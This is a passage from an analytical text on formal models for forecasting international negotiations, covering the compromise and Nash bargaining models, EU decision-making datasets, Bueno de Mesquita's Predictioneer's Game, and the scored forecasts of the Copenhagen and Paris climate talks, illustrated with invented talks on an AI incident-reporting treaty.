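### Why an average can stand in for a bargain

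In *Institutional realism and bargaining models*, another chapter of the book, Achen worked out the compromise model's basis in bargaining theory. A short version of the argument needs only a little algebra.

Divide the issue scale by 100, so that positions run from 0 to 1. As before, *x* is a party's position, *s* its salience as a fraction, *c* its capability and *y* the outcome. Assume that a party's loss from a deal is quadratic, meaning that it grows with the square of the distance:

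loss from a deal = *s* × (*y* − *x*)²

A deal 40 points away is then four times as bad as a deal 20 points away. Let *K* be what a party loses if the talks fail, and assume for now that it is the same for everyone. The party's gain from a deal is *K* − *s*(*y* − *x*)². In the version of the Nash solution that allows for unequal power, the outcome maximises the product of all these gains, each raised to the power *c*. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

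maximise Σ *c* × ln[*K* − *s*(*y* − *x*)²]

If failure is much worse than any deal on the table, *K* is large compared with *s*(*y* − *x*)². For a small loss *L*, ln(*K* − *L*) is approximately ln *K* − *L*/*K*. The sum is then a constant minus (1/*K*) × Σ *cs*(*y* − *x*)², so maximising it means minimising

Σ *c* × *s* × (*y* − *x*)²

The minimum lies where the slope is zero, at Σ *cs*(*y* − *x*) = 0, which gives

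*y* = Σ (*c* × *s* × *x*) ÷ Σ (*c* × *s*)

This is the compromise model, which gave 45.5 in the invented talks on incident reporting. The exact Nash solution for those talks is 45.8 if failure is five times as bad for every government as the worst possible deal would be for a party with full salience (*K* = 5).

Butler (2004), in *Modeling Compromise at the International Table*, points out that the Nash solution allows no compromise in a standard model if losses grow in proportion to distance rather than to its square. If two equally powerful parties are at 30 and 70 and the status quo is at 0, proportional losses give them gains of 60 − *y* and *y* from an outcome *y* between their positions. The product of these gains is largest at 30, so the party closer to the status quo gets exactly what it wants. With quadratic losses the outcome is about 37, because the party at 30 loses little from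 the first few points of concession.

Nobody has measured whether governments' losses are quadratic. It seems plausible that their losses grow faster as an outcome moves further from their position, but a government with a red line would not fit a quadratic curve.

### When one party can do without a deal

The derivation also assumed that failure hurts everyone equally. If *K* differs between parties, the same approximation gives each party a weight of *c* × *s* ÷ *K*. A party that loses less from failure therefore has more influence.

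Suppose that Party A, the powerful government that wants no reporting duty, would lose only a tenth as much from failure as the others, so its *K* is 0.5 and theirs is 5. With capability times salience expressed as a fraction, the weights change as follows.

| Party | Position | Weight if failure hurts all equally | Weight if A loses a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 12 | 120 |
| B | 40 | 8 | 8 |
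| C | 70 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| D | 100 | 6 | 6 |
| Forecast | | 46 | 12 |

The forecast drops from a non-binding promise to almost nothing, though Party A would still accept any deal up to about 91 rather than no deal. Party A gets its way because the others need an agreement much more than it does.

If A loses nothing when the talks fail, the approximation no longer holds. The Nash solution then leaves the outcome at 0, as the veto rule does, while the compromise model still gives 46 because it has no term for the consequences of failure.

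So an analyst has to estimate how harmful failure would be before choosing a formula, and it is easy to get this wrong. One example is the budget rules that EU governments adopted for the euro and revised between 1997 and 2013. The reforms raised 35 disputed issues, each with a legal status quo, usually the existing rule. But the governments were deciding on whole packages. Failure in 1997 would probably have kept some countries out of the euro, and failure during the debt crisis would have delayed bailouts.

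| Forecast for the euro reforms | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Compromise model | 18.5 |
| Procedural, failure very costly | 20.0 |
| Plain average | 20.3 |
| Nash, ignoring the status quo | 20.7 |
| Procedural, status quo taken issue by issue | 31.4 |
| Nash, status quo taken issue by issue | 47.9 |

The two versions of each theory differ mainly in what they assume happens if governments fail to agree. The versions that let a government fall back on the existing rule for each issue predicted far too little reform. When failure was assumed to be too harmful for any government to walk away, the procedural model was nearly as accurate as the compromise model. The procedural model was closer to the outcome on 18 issues and the compromise model on 11, but the procedural model made larger errors when it was wrong.

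These results suggest that procedural models did badly in 2006 partly because the status quo in the data understated how bad failure would be, but 35 issues from one policy area are not enough to prove it. For treaty talks, it helps to ask what each government would lose if the whole agreement collapsed, even when the dispute is about a single clause.

### The talks that failed

The 2006 comparison left out failed talks, which probably made the compromise model look more accurate than it is. The average works best when failure would hurt everyone, and those talks are also more likely to reach a decision. Talks in which a powerful party could comfortably walk away are more likely to end without a law, and so to be left out.

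Studying only the negotiations that end in a deal could greatly understate a model's error. In a hypothetical set of 100 negotiations like the one on incident reporting, governments reach a deal in 70, and the compromise model misses by 20 points. The other 30 collapse and the outcome stays at 0, so the forecast of 46 misses by 46 points. A researcher who studied only the deals would report an average error of 20 points, but the average over all 100 negotiations would be about 28.

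Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that their main finding, that Europeans decide by consensus, may partly reflect this choice of cases. They suggest studying proposals that the Commission withdrew or governments shelved, to learn when consensus breaks down. Leaving out those proposals may not matter much for the EU, which has a permanent Commission to draft proposals and ministers who will meet again whatever happens. It also had an established policy to fall back on for 125 of the 162 issues. A first treaty among rivals has few of these advantages, so more of its proposals are likely to be withdrawn or shelved.

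The average is also little help in spotting such cases. Schneider and colleagues compare it to forecasting that tomorrow's weather will be like today's, which is usually right but gives no warning of a storm.

### Did noisy data favour the averages?

Researchers later extended the interviews to cover the EU's enlargements of 2004 and 2007. The resulting dataset, which Thomson, Arregui and colleagues describe in *A new dataset on decision-making in the European Union*, contains 331 disputed issues from 125 proposals. Thomson's tests, published in 2011, broadly confirmed the earlier ranking. The plain average and a Nash solution that left out the status quo had the lowest errors, and procedural models again did poorly.

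Slapin, in *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union*, argued that these data could not settle the matter because errors in the scores affect some formulas more than others. Suppose the existing law is at 0, the Council is at 30 and Parliament is at 80, and Parliament can make a take-it-or-leave-it proposal. A procedural model predicts 60, twice the Council's distance from the existing law. If an expert mistakenly puts the Council at 35, the prediction becomes 70, so a 5-point error in the score produces a 10-point error in the prediction. The average of the two positions moves by only 2.5 points. When the average includes more parties, errors in opposite directions also tend to cancel.

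To see how much this matters, Slapin simulated negotiations in which a procedural model of this kind determined the outcomes. Two parties bargained over 150 issues, and he added random errors to the positions, the status quo and the outcomes. He then ran a regression to see whether the procedural model or the Nash solution appeared to explain the results better. He did this 1,000 times for each size of error.

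| Standard deviation of the errors (points) | How often the true model came out ahead |
|---|---|
| 2 | always |
| 4 | 77% |
| 8 | less than 2% |

Errors of 8 points seem modest for scores that experts supply from memory. If the real errors are that large, the compromise model could have come closest in the 2006 comparison even if EU negotiators followed the procedural rules exactly.

In *Testing models of legislative decision-making with measurement error*, Leinaweaver and Thomson (2014) accept that measurement error is important but dispute several of Slapin's assumptions. They argue that one unrealistic assumption drives his result, and that the bargaining models still predict more accurately than their rivals without it. Slapin's simulation uses only two parties and one simple procedure, so it shows that the 2006 ranking could be wrong but doesn't establish that it is.

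The dispute matters more for understanding the EU than for forecasting. A forecaster of AI talks will also have noisy scores, probably noisier than those from Brussels, where officials know each other well. A formula that tolerates errors is useful then, even if it misdescribes the bargaining. Error tolerance also mattered for the euro reforms. As researchers added more random error to the positions, the procedural model that assumed failure to agree would be damaging fell from second place to third from last.

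Measurement error could also hide who has influence. According to Slapin, Thomson's estimates gave the European Parliament and the Commission at most 30 per cent of the Council's influence, and often much less. The Council's position in such studies is averaged from many governments' positions, whereas Parliament and the Commission each have a single score, which is likely to be less accurate. Slapin thinks this makes Parliament look weaker than it is, especially on laws that it and the Council must both approve. An analyst who took Parliament's capability from these estimates might therefore set it too low.

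*A new dataset on legislative decision-making in the European Union* (Arregui and Perarnaud, 2022) expanded the data to 363 issues over twenty years. The 2026 release by Bicchi and Arregui covers the 2019 to 2024 parliamentary term and records what each party group wanted before the negotiations, along with the final outcome. This could improve on the older practice of treating Parliament as having a single position. The repository lists the files as under embargo, so other researchers may have to wait to compare the models on them.

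## Bueno de Mesquita's second model and its test on the same data

On the 162 European issues, Bueno de Mesquita's expected-utility model was no more accurate than always guessing 50. By the time he calculated that model's errors, he had a second one, the *Predictioneer's Game*, which shares its name with his 2009 book. He tested the new model on the same issues in 2011. It needs one more input and far more computation than the first, and he accepts that it has to forecast clearly better to justify the added complexity.

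### How two parties play the game

In the expected-utility model, a party could only challenge a rival or leave it alone. The Predictioneer's Game lets the parties bargain as well. Its moves come from a model of international conflict that Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman published in 1992. As *Predicting Paris* describes them, they run as follows when Party A moves first against Party B:

1. A makes a proposal or stays silent. If A stays silent, B can make the first proposal instead.
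2. B accepts A's proposal or makes a counter-proposal.
3. A offers a compromise or tries to coerce B, which imposes costs on B.
4. If A offered a compromise, B negotiates or tries to coerce A.
5. Whichever party faces coercion retaliates or gives in.

The program runs the game for every pair in both orders, because the parties don't know who will move first. That makes 12 games per round for four governments, and up to 240 for the sixteen countries and blocs in the Paris study.

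Neither party knows what kind of opponent it faces. B may be a *hawk*, who prefers coercion to compromise, or a *dove*, who prefers compromise. B may also be *retaliatory*, meaning it resists coercion, or *pacific*, meaning it gives in. A starts by treating each possibility as equally likely, then uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities on new evidence.

Let *D* be the probability that B is a dove and *R* the probability that B would retaliate. *V* is what a negotiated compromise is worth to A, and *W* is what getting its own way is worth. A then compares:

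offer a compromise = *D* × *V* + (1 − *D*) × (the better of resisting and giving in)

coerce = *R* × (*V* − *a* − *f*) + (1 − *R*) × (*W* − *f*)

Here *f* is the utility A loses by coercing, and *a* is the extra utility it loses if B resists. Suppose *W* = 1, *V* = 0.6, *f* = 0.1 and *a* = 0.3, and A's better reply to a hawk is worth 0.4. With *D* and *R* at 0.5, a compromise offer is worth 0.50 and coercion is worth 0.55, so A coerces.

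Suppose B then makes a tough counter-proposal. A thinks a retaliatory party would do this 80 per cent of the time and a pacific one 40 per cent. Bayes' rule raises *R* to (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 0.67. Because B looks tougher, coercion is now worth only 0.43 to A, so A offers a compromise instead.

### What resolve adds

The extra input is called *resolve*, a misleading name because a high score means a flexible party. The scale runs from 0, for a party that refuses any compromise, to 100, for one that would accept any outcome to get a deal. In *Judging Judgment*, Bueno de Mesquita calls the same input flexibility.

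Resolve differs from salience. In the invented talks on incident reporting, Party D cares more than anyone else, but it might still prefer a weak deal to none and score 80. Another government might care little about reporting but refuse on principle to change its position.

The program uses resolve to decide which proposals are credible. A proposal is credible if the target would give in to coercion over it, or if the move it requires, as a percentage of the whole range, is smaller than the target's resolve score. If Party A stands at 0 with a resolve of 20, a proposal to meet at 40 has no effect unless somebody can coerce Party A. With a resolve of 50, Party A would consider the same proposal.

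Each party then moves to the weighted average of the credible proposals it has received. The forecast is the average of all credible proposals, weighted by capability times salience and smoothed over neighbouring rounds. The program therefore applies the compromise model's formula to proposals instead of opening positions. The two models gave the same forecast on 63 of the 162 European issues.

### Theory and rules of thumb

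The model takes its sequence of moves, uncertainty about opponents and updating of beliefs from game theory. The theory doesn't determine how large the costs of coercion are, how the inputs change between rounds or when the talks end. Bueno de Mesquita sets these with his own rules, which he openly calls arbitrary. One rule stops the game when the parties' combined payoff is about to fall, which is strange for talks among rivals because one government may walk out while the others are still gaining. The version in the Paris study also stops if a party with a veto would rather end the game than continue.

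When Bueno de Mesquita removed the parties' uncertainty about one another's costs, the forecasts became less accurate. He takes this as a sign that his rules capture something real. But the rules may just fit the cases he tried them on, and he left testing alternatives to later work.

The formula for the status quo is a particular problem for treaty talks. With positions on a scale from 0 to 1, it is:

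value of the status quo = 1 − *s* × (*x* − *m*)²

Here *x* is the party's position, *s* its salience and *m* the weighted average of all positions. The formula measures how satisfied a party is with where the talks seem to be heading, not with what would happen if they failed. In the invented talks, *m* is 0.46, so Party A, which wants no duty, gets 0.88, and Party C, which wants a legal duty, gets 0.95. If the talks fail, there is no duty, and replacing *m* with that status quo of 0 gives A a value of 1 and C only 0.56. In talks on a first AI treaty, the published formula would understate the bargaining power of a government that is happy without one.

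### The 2011 test

Robert Thomson gave Bueno de Mesquita data on nine further European issues for which experts had estimated resolve. The original 162 issues had no such estimates, so he set resolve to 50 for every party. He ran each test twice, once with equal capabilities and once with formal voting power on issues that a majority could decide. The mean absolute errors were:

| Issues | New model, equal capability | Weighted average, equal capability | New model, voting power | Weighted average, voting power |
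|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 with resolve scores | 8.9 | 11.8 | 8.9 | 11.8 |
| 37 with no earlier policy | 16.9 | 19.4 | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| 111 new rather than amended | 23.4 | 23.8 | 28.0 | 24.7 |
| All 162 | 22.8 | 22.5 | 25.8 | 23.7 |

The second model's error of 8.9 is very good, compared with 21.5 for the expected-utility model on the same nine issues. But its advantage over the weighted average totals only 26 points across the nine issues, so one issue could account for all of it.

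To see how much resolve mattered, Bueno de Mesquita replaced the experts' resolve scores on these nine issues with 50 for everyone. The mean error rose to about 22, with a standard deviation of about 31, which suggests that one or two very large misses caused most of the increase. He concludes that the model needs proper resolve data. Without those data, the bargaining simulation's error was nearly twice that of the weighted average.

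The model did better than the average when it used resolve data, but the average did not use those data. A fairer test would give both methods the same information. For example, an analyst could multiply each party's weight by 100 minus its resolve score, so that stubborn parties have more influence on the result. If Parties A, B, C and D had resolve scores of 20, 70, 40 and 60, this would lower the compromise forecast from 46 to 38. Bueno de Mesquita made no such comparison, so the improvement may have come from the experts' extra information and not from the game.

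The Nash solution with salience, which Schneider, Finke and Bailer had tested on the 162 issues, had a mean error of 19.5 points, lower than that of either method. It also had a lower mean error than the Predictioneer's Game under each of the four EU procedures in the data. Bueno de Mesquita acknowledges this but points out that Schneider and his coauthors had not published median errors.

### Does coercion explain the results?

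Bueno de Mesquita argues that most EU decisions are too cooperative for his model, so he looked for issues on which governments were more likely to use pressure. He expected more real bargaining, and less trading of favours, on the 37 issues where the EU had no established policy to fall back on than on the other 125.

The results with equal capabilities fit this explanation. The model beat the weighted average by 2.5 points on the 37 issues. On the other 125, it was about a point worse than the average, with errors of about 24.5 and 23.4 respectively, calculated from his figures.

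However, the advantage on the 37 issues disappears when the model uses voting power instead of equal capabilities. Bueno de Mesquita prefers equal capabilities because EU governments treat one another with roughly equal respect, which he attributes to their cooperative habits. But he selected these 37 issues because they should be less cooperative than the rest. If governments were pressuring each other, differences in power should matter more. *Judging Judgment* gives only the equal-capability figures for these issues, so its readers can't see how much the result depends on that choice.

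Bueno de Mesquita also designed his expected-utility model for coercive bargaining, so it too should do relatively better on the 37 issues. Its mean error was 7.7 points higher than the weighted average's on all 162 issues and 10 points higher on the 37, but the gap in median error shrank from about 6 points to 1.4.

The choice between mean and median matters for the new model as well. On all 162 issues, Bueno de Mesquita emphasises its lower median error, 12.7 against 14.4, because the means are almost equal. On the 37 issues, the median voter prediction had the lowest median error, 5.0 against the new model's 8.2, and there he emphasises the mean. Both measures are reasonable and he reports both, but having two makes it easier to find one on which the model does better.

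He also used stepwise regression, in which a program picks the forecast that best fits the outcomes and adds another only if it improves the fit. The program picked the new model for the sets of nine, 37 and 111 issues, but the weighted average for all 162. It did the same when he removed the issues on which the two forecasts were identical. This is some evidence that the new model contains useful information. But when two forecasts are similar, a small difference in fit can decide which one the program picks, and adding the other then improves the fit little.

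I find the missing-input explanation better supported than the one about coercion.

The nine issues on which the model did best came from the same cooperative EU, and the resolve data set them apart. Nobody recorded whether governments made threats on the 37 issues, and the lack of an earlier policy is only an indirect sign of threats. In 2011 the model's inventor wrote the rules, chose the subsets and did the scoring. A stronger test would have independent researchers identify the coercive cases before anyone ran the model.

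### The demand for probabilities

A forecast of 46 does not show whether the analyst is nearly certain of it or thinks the talks could end almost anywhere. In *Real time, time series forecasting of inter- and intra-state political conflict*, Brandt, Freeman and Schrodt objected that Bueno de Mesquita's models ignored experts' uncertainty about the inputs. They argued that good forecasts should account for uncertainty, appear in near real time and show how the result depends on policy. They used statistical models of coded events to forecast conflict between Israelis and Palestinians in 2010.

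He replied in the same journal issue that he had been dealing with this uncertainty for more than ten years by varying the inputs and reporting 95 per cent ranges. He conceded that his models still predicted timing imperfectly, but said he had handled this by asking experts how long a round of bargaining would take. *Racing Horses* (Brandt, Freeman and Schrodt, July 2011) repeated the charge that he made no apparent effort to measure his experts' uncertainty.

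His reply answers the claim that the models can't handle uncertain inputs. But the width of the range depends on how much the analyst varies those inputs, and an analyst who doesn't ask the experts has to guess how much to vary them. The 2011 test scored only single-number forecasts, so it provides no evidence that his 95 per cent ranges contain the outcome 95 per cent of the time.

Brandt and colleagues recommend tools that score a whole probability distribution, including the continuous rank probability score. For a single-number forecast, this score equals the absolute error. Suppose the reporting talks are equally likely to collapse, leaving the outcome at 0, or to produce a legal duty at 70. Whichever happens, a forecaster who gives each result a 50 per cent chance gets a penalty of 17.5 points, while one who predicts the midpoint, 35, gets 35 points. The split forecast is also much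 more useful to a diplomat when talks may fail.

### Tests by other researchers

Bueno de Mesquita put several versions of the program online, including one for students and academic researchers. His own students used the model to forecast foreign policy crises. He reports that they identified the growing influence of the Taliban and al-Qaeda in Pakistan about seven months before the *New York Times* reported it. This single success, though impressive, is little evidence of how often the students were right.

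Two later studies by outsiders used the older expected-utility model, so they do not show whether the Predictioneer's Game is accurate. Eftekhari and Rahimi (2014), in *Preana*, rebuilt the older model and added a procedure by which parties learn from failed challenges. They report reproducing Bueno de Mesquita's results with over 90 per cent accuracy, but that figure measures agreement with his output, not with what happened. Özdamar (2019), in *An Application of Expected Utility Modeling and Game Theory in IR*, used the older model to forecast the bargaining over Iran's nuclear programme. The Paris study does test the Predictioneer's Game against other methods, although Bueno de Mesquita co-wrote it, and the Game missed by more than the average of the experts' forecasts did.

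### Coercion and resolve in AI talks

If the model works best where bargaining is coercive, it is poorly suited to forecasting EU legislation on AI. It is also poorly suited to forecasting which technical standard will prevail if companies' purchases determine that, because Bueno de Mesquita doesn't recommend the model where market forces alone decide the outcome.

A treaty between military rivals would be closer to what he had in mind. A government that controls the supply of advanced chips, for instance, could threaten to withhold them. But it might not do so over a duty to report incidents, and delegations that meet every year may prefer to trade favours. The analyst would need evidence of threats over the specific issue, not just of rivalry between the governments.

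Resolve would be harder to estimate than position. In the Paris study, the researchers judged both salience and resolve from interviews and from how often and how strongly parties had stated their positions. Strong language could mean that a government cares a great deal, that it won't compromise, or both, so researchers can't easily get two independent scores from it. Bueno de Mesquita also notes that, to win concessions, a party may bluff about its resolve.

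Public statements on AI would have the same problems. A government's past conduct might be a better guide, such as whether it has ever accepted a text it had called unacceptable. An analyst could also run the model several times with different resolve scores for each party, including one run with every party at 50. If the forecast changes from a voluntary promise to a binding law when Party A's score rises from 20 to 50, the analyst should find out more about Party A before relying on either result.

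## Forecasting the Copenhagen and Paris climate talks

The closest precedents for forecasting a global treaty on AI are the United Nations climate conferences in Copenhagen in 2009 and Paris in 2015. Almost every government took part, any agreement needed everyone's consent, and researchers published model forecasts before the final talks. For Paris, they also asked experts to forecast the same issues on the same scales.

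### Two forecasts of failure

Governments went to Copenhagen to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol. Frans Stokman, the Dutch sociologist behind the exchange model, forecast that two disputes would block a comprehensive deal: whether the new treaty should extend the Kyoto Protocol, and whether developing countries would have to cut emissions in a way that others could measure and verify. Pashley recounts in *'Predictioneers' forecast Paris climate talks outcome with game theory* that Stokman expected a weak, voluntary agreement with slightly deeper pledges and a limited fund for adapting to climate change.

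Bueno de Mesquita's forecasts were more pessimistic. Grist's *The computer has spoken* (2009) reproduced a magazine account of his model run, in which most countries reneged on their emissions targets. In October 2009, he wrote in *Foreign Policy* that the Copenhagen conference would be a bust.

Both men were right to be pessimistic. Governments only "noted" the Copenhagen Accord, and Brookings (2016) lists six countries as dissenting. Most delegates left disappointed with what they considered a weak agreement, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009). The accord let developing countries verify their own actions, subject to international consultations that would respect their sovereignty.

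Many people without a model were also pessimistic. Michael Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that summer that the odds of a comprehensive treaty in December were "vanishingly small", as quoted later in Food First's *Is the Paris Climate Conference Designed to Fail?*. *Copenhagen and the Consequences* explains that the odds worsened in the autumn, when it became clear that the US Congress would not pass a climate bill in time. Many governments, however, had seemed to think a full treaty possible only a few weeks earlier, according to *The Day after Copenhagen*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

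Stokman's forecast is the more useful of the two because he named the disputes that would cause trouble. But the claims that it was accurate come partly from papers he co-wrote, and they give no numerical score. An Australian research centre ran a play-money prediction market with more than 100 participants during the conference. This might have provided a comparison, but CEEM's *The Copenhagen Prediction Market*, which describes the market, gives no accuracy figures.

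Bueno de Mesquita's later climate forecasts were less accurate. In Scientific American's *Game Theory* (2010), he argued that governments would probably never conclude a major treaty to cut greenhouse gases, and that any such treaty would not work. He also thought the 2011 conference would probably repeat Copenhagen's failure. Instead, governments that year launched the process that led to the Paris Agreement. He was wrong about whether governments would sign an agreement, though he could still be right that it won't work. His correct forecast of Copenhagen's failure is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because someone who forecast failure every time would also have been right.

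### How two governments trade

The exchange model starts from the compromise model's forecast for each issue and assumes that everyone expects this outcome if the issue is settled on its own. It then searches for pairs of parties that could both do better by trading concessions across two issues.

Suppose the four governments in the invented talks on incident reporting also disagree about confidentiality. At 0 on this new scale, regulators publish every report in full, and at 100 they keep every report secret. Party A wants to protect its companies' trade secrets and cares more about confidentiality than about how binding the duty is. Party C has the opposite priorities. The table gives each party's position, with its salience in brackets.

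| Party | Capability | Binding duty | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 (60) | 100 (90) |
| B | 80 | 40 (50) | 50 (50) |
| C | 60 | 70 (90) | 20 (30) |
| D | 30 | 100 (100) | 0 (40) |
| Expected outcome | | 45.5 | 71 |

A and C can trade because they are on opposite sides of the expected outcome on both issues, and each cares more about a different issue. A will accept a firmer duty if C accepts more secrecy.

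To work out how far each moves, assume that a party's loss on an issue is its salience, as a fraction, times the distance between its position and the outcome. Let *u* be the rise in the expected outcome on the binding duty and *v* the rise on confidentiality. Then:

A's gain = 0.9*v* − 0.6*u*

C's gain = 0.9*u* − 0.3*v*

The exchange model requires the two gains to be equal, which gives *v* = 1.25*u*. C can move at most 80 points on confidentiality, from 20 to A's position at 100. C has 1,800 of the 16,000 units of weight on that issue, so this move raises the expected outcome by 9 points, from 71 to 80. The outcome on the binding duty must then rise by 7.2 points, from 45.5 to 52.7. A has 6,000 of the 18,400 units of weight on that issue, so it has to move from 0 to about 22. A and C each gain about 3.8.

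The other two governments, B and D, had no say in this package. B wanted 40 and 50, and both outcomes moved further from those positions, so B loses 0.5 × 7.2 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.1, which is more than A and C gain together. D gains 7.2 from the firmer duty and loses 3.6 from the extra secrecy, for a net gain of 3.6. Economists call such side effects *externalities*. If the talks require unanimity, B has a good reason to block the package.

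With more parties, the program carries out the most valuable trades first. Two parties trade only if neither has a better offer, and afterwards neither may make a deal that spoils the other's gain. In the next round, each party starts between its old position and the one it traded to, closer to the old one if it cares a lot about the issue. Researchers usually run ten rounds. They then add up each party's gains and losses, including those from other parties' trades, and treat a large net loss for a powerful party as a warning that it may oppose the agreement.

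One objection to requiring equal gains is that it assumes A's and C's satisfaction can be measured in the same units. *Predicting Paris* acknowledges this, but replies that people in bargaining experiments tend to settle on equal payoffs, and that other exchange rates can produce a deadlock in which no two parties want the same trade.

### What the researchers published before Paris

For the Paris talks, Stokman and Bueno de Mesquita worked with four other researchers. The team identified 13 disputed issues, from the size of climate finance to the emissions goal for 2100, and gave each a scale from 0 to 100. They covered 16 parties, some single countries and some blocs such as the African Group. They estimated the parties' positions by analysing 185 documents the parties had submitted since 2011 and by interviewing negotiators.

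Two members of the team, Steffen Kallbekken and Håkon Sælen, surveyed experts from 9 to 20 September 2015, more than two months before the Paris conference. They invited 104 people and 38 replied. A third of the respondents were researchers and a quarter were negotiators. Most came from Western Europe and other rich countries. Kallbekken and Sælen asked them to give the outcome they expected, even if they wanted a different one.

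Stokman and Thomson (2015) published the exchange model's forecasts on 16 October in *Forecasting the Paris 2015 UNFCCC Negotiations*. They gave China and the United States a capability of 100 each, the European Union 75 and Brazil 70. The model found 129 possible trades in the first round and 1,330 over ten rounds. In one, the United States would give way on who pays for climate finance in return for China giving way on how to divide obligations between rich and poor countries.

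Stokman and Thomson expected broad agreement on ten issues and serious obstacles on three. They also ran a version in which governments could trade only within groups of related issues, such as finance. Nine issues then became potential obstacles, and they warned that an agreement would be far more difficult to reach.

The team later found evidence that governments had negotiated finance largely separately from the other issues, yet still reached an agreement. The version of the model with separate groups came closer to the terms of that agreement, even though it had made an agreement look less likely. This doesn't refute Stokman and Thomson, who had not predicted failure. But it suggests that a model can predict the terms of a deal fairly well even if it is poor at predicting whether there will be one.

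They had also scored how much each party wanted any agreement at all, giving the small island states 100, the United States 50, Russia 10 and the Arab states 5. These scores might have helped, because in bargaining theory a party that can live with failure should get better terms, but the exchange model doesn't use them.

Forecasts from the Predictioneer's Game followed on 10 November. Sprinz and Bueno de Mesquita called their report, also titled *Predicting Paris*, a feasibility test because analysts normally apply that model to individual actors rather than blocs of countries. They covered 11 issues and left out the emissions goals for 2050 and 2100, on which several parties, including China and Brazil, had no clear position.

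### The scores

After the conference, the team placed each outcome on its scale and calculated the errors. Below, "restrictive" means the version of the exchange model that allows trades only within groups of related issues, and "inclusive" means the version that allows trades across all 13 issues.

| Forecast | Mean absolute error | Issues within 10 points | Issues off by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
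| Average of the experts | 14.92 | 6 | 1 |
| Exchange model, restrictive | 18.62 | 2 | 1 |
| Predictioneer's Game | 19.54 | 4 | 2 |
| Individual experts | 20.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Exchange model, inclusive | 24.38 | 0 | 3 |

The team compared the methods in pairs with a sign test, which counts the issues on which one forecast is closer than the other. The only statistically significant difference was that the average of the experts' forecasts beat the individual experts on all 13 issues.

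Arithmetic nearly guaranteed that result. The team measured individual accuracy by averaging the 38 experts' errors, and the error of an average forecast can never exceed the average of the individual errors. Suppose the outcome is 50 and two experts say 30 and 60. Their errors are 20 and 10, which average 15, but their average forecast is 45, which misses by only 5. If they had said 30 and 40, both too low, their average forecast would miss by 15, the same as their average error. The gap of about 6 points is still informative because it shows that experts often erred in opposite directions.

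The comparisons between experts and models were less clear. The experts' average forecast was closer to the outcome than the restrictive exchange model's on eight issues and further away on five, a split that chance could easily produce (p = 0.58). It was closer than the Predictioneer's Game on nine issues and further away on four (p = 0.27), and closer than the inclusive exchange model on ten and further away on three (p = 0.09). Between the restrictive exchange model and the Predictioneer's Game, each was closer on six issues, and they tied on one.

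### Three simpler forecasts

The team didn't compare the models with a naive baseline, but the published forecasts and outcomes are enough to calculate one. Always guessing 50 would have produced a mean error of 18.85, matching the best model. It would also have matched the experts' average forecast on a sign test, with each closer on six issues and the two equally close on one. This partly reflects luck, since three of the 13 outcomes were exactly 50.

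Another simple method is to use the experts' most common answer on each issue as the forecast. Kallbekken and Sælen's survey report, also called *Predicting Paris*, describes how the answers were distributed. The most common answer matched the coded outcome exactly on six issues.

A third option is to average the experts' forecast with the restrictive exchange model's. This could help if the two make different mistakes. Their forecasts had little in common. In slides for *Predicting Paris*, the team reported a correlation of −0.18 between them, compared with 0.65 between the two bargaining models. The agreement between the bargaining models doesn't independently confirm either one, because both used much the same inputs.

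The table gives mean absolute errors calculated from the published figures, with and without the two long-term goals.

| Forecast | All 13 issues | 11 issues, without the 2050 and 2100 goals |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular expert answer | 13.1 | 7.3 |
| Half experts' average, half restrictive exchange model | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Experts' average | 14.9 | 11.6 |
| Exchange model, restrictive | 18.6 | 17.1 |
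| Always 50 | 18.8 | 15.9 |
| Predictioneer's Game | 19.5 | 19.3 |
| Exchange model, inclusive | 24.4 | 22.5 |

(For the Predictioneer's Game on 11 issues, the article prints 18.02, which doesn't match its own list of forecasts.)

Combining the experts' forecasts with the model's lowers the error by about a point on the 13 issues and not at all on the 11. The whole gain comes from the 2100 goal, where the experts were much too pessimistic. Predicting the most popular answer does very well on the 11 issues, but this method was chosen after the results were known, and it missed the 2100 goal by 80 points. With so few issues, none of these rankings proves much. They do put the burden of proof on the models, since every model did worse than always guessing 50 on the 11 issues for which the team had the better data.

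The Paris study doesn't show whether simulating the trades improved on the weighted average. The exchange model calculates this compromise forecast as its first step, but the team didn't report how accurate it was.

### Where the models and the experts went wrong

The models' forecasts for climate finance were among their worst. Rich countries had already promised $100 billion a year, and both the experts and the models predicted how much more they would offer. The experts' average forecast was 17 on the scale, while the models' forecasts ranged from 41 to 60, or from about $200 billion to $300 billion a year. The outcome was 20, which represented an unspecified increase.

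The models probably went wrong because they average over all parties, including the countries that would receive the money, even though the countries that had to pay could refuse. Sprinz and Bueno de Mesquita saw this danger beforehand, noting that every industrialised country remained below the model's forecast range and that some might use a veto. The experts seem to have reasoned the same way, since 95 per cent of them expected either no new target or an unspecified increase. For an issue like this, an analyst should probably start from the veto rule and treat the payers as the parties whose consent is necessary. An AI treaty that asked a few governments to share computing power with the rest would raise the same problem.

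The models did better than the experts on the emissions goal for 2100. They predicted 85 to 91, the experts' average was 33, and the outcome was 80, a goal of zero net emissions. A goal that distant requires little of today's governments, so their stated positions may have predicted what they would sign. But the models missed the 2050 goal by 37 to 59 points, and the data for both issues lacked the positions of China and Brazil, so the success on 2100 could be luck.

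The exchange model's tendency to predict extreme outcomes also made its forecasts less accurate. In the invented trade between A and C, the outcome on confidentiality moved from 71 to 80, further from the middle. The team explained in its slides that this is likely when one side cares much more about an issue than the other, because the side that cares less trades its position away. One issue in the talks was how fully the agreement would cover *loss and damage*, meaning harm from climate change that countries can't prevent or adapt to. The inclusive version predicted 10, a mention only in the preamble, but the agreement gave the subject its own article, which the team coded as 30.

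None of the models accounts for changes of mood, such as the one in September 2015, when presidents Obama and Xi publicly committed themselves to finding an agreement. Sælen told Pashley that such shifts were "impossible to capture in the models". Experts can take them into account, but they were evidently still too pessimistic about 2100.

### Ranges and deadlines

Sprinz and Bueno de Mesquita published a 95 per cent range for each of their 11 forecasts. If the ranges had been reliable, about ten of the outcomes would have fallen inside them. According to the team's later coding of the outcomes, only three did, one of them exactly on the edge.

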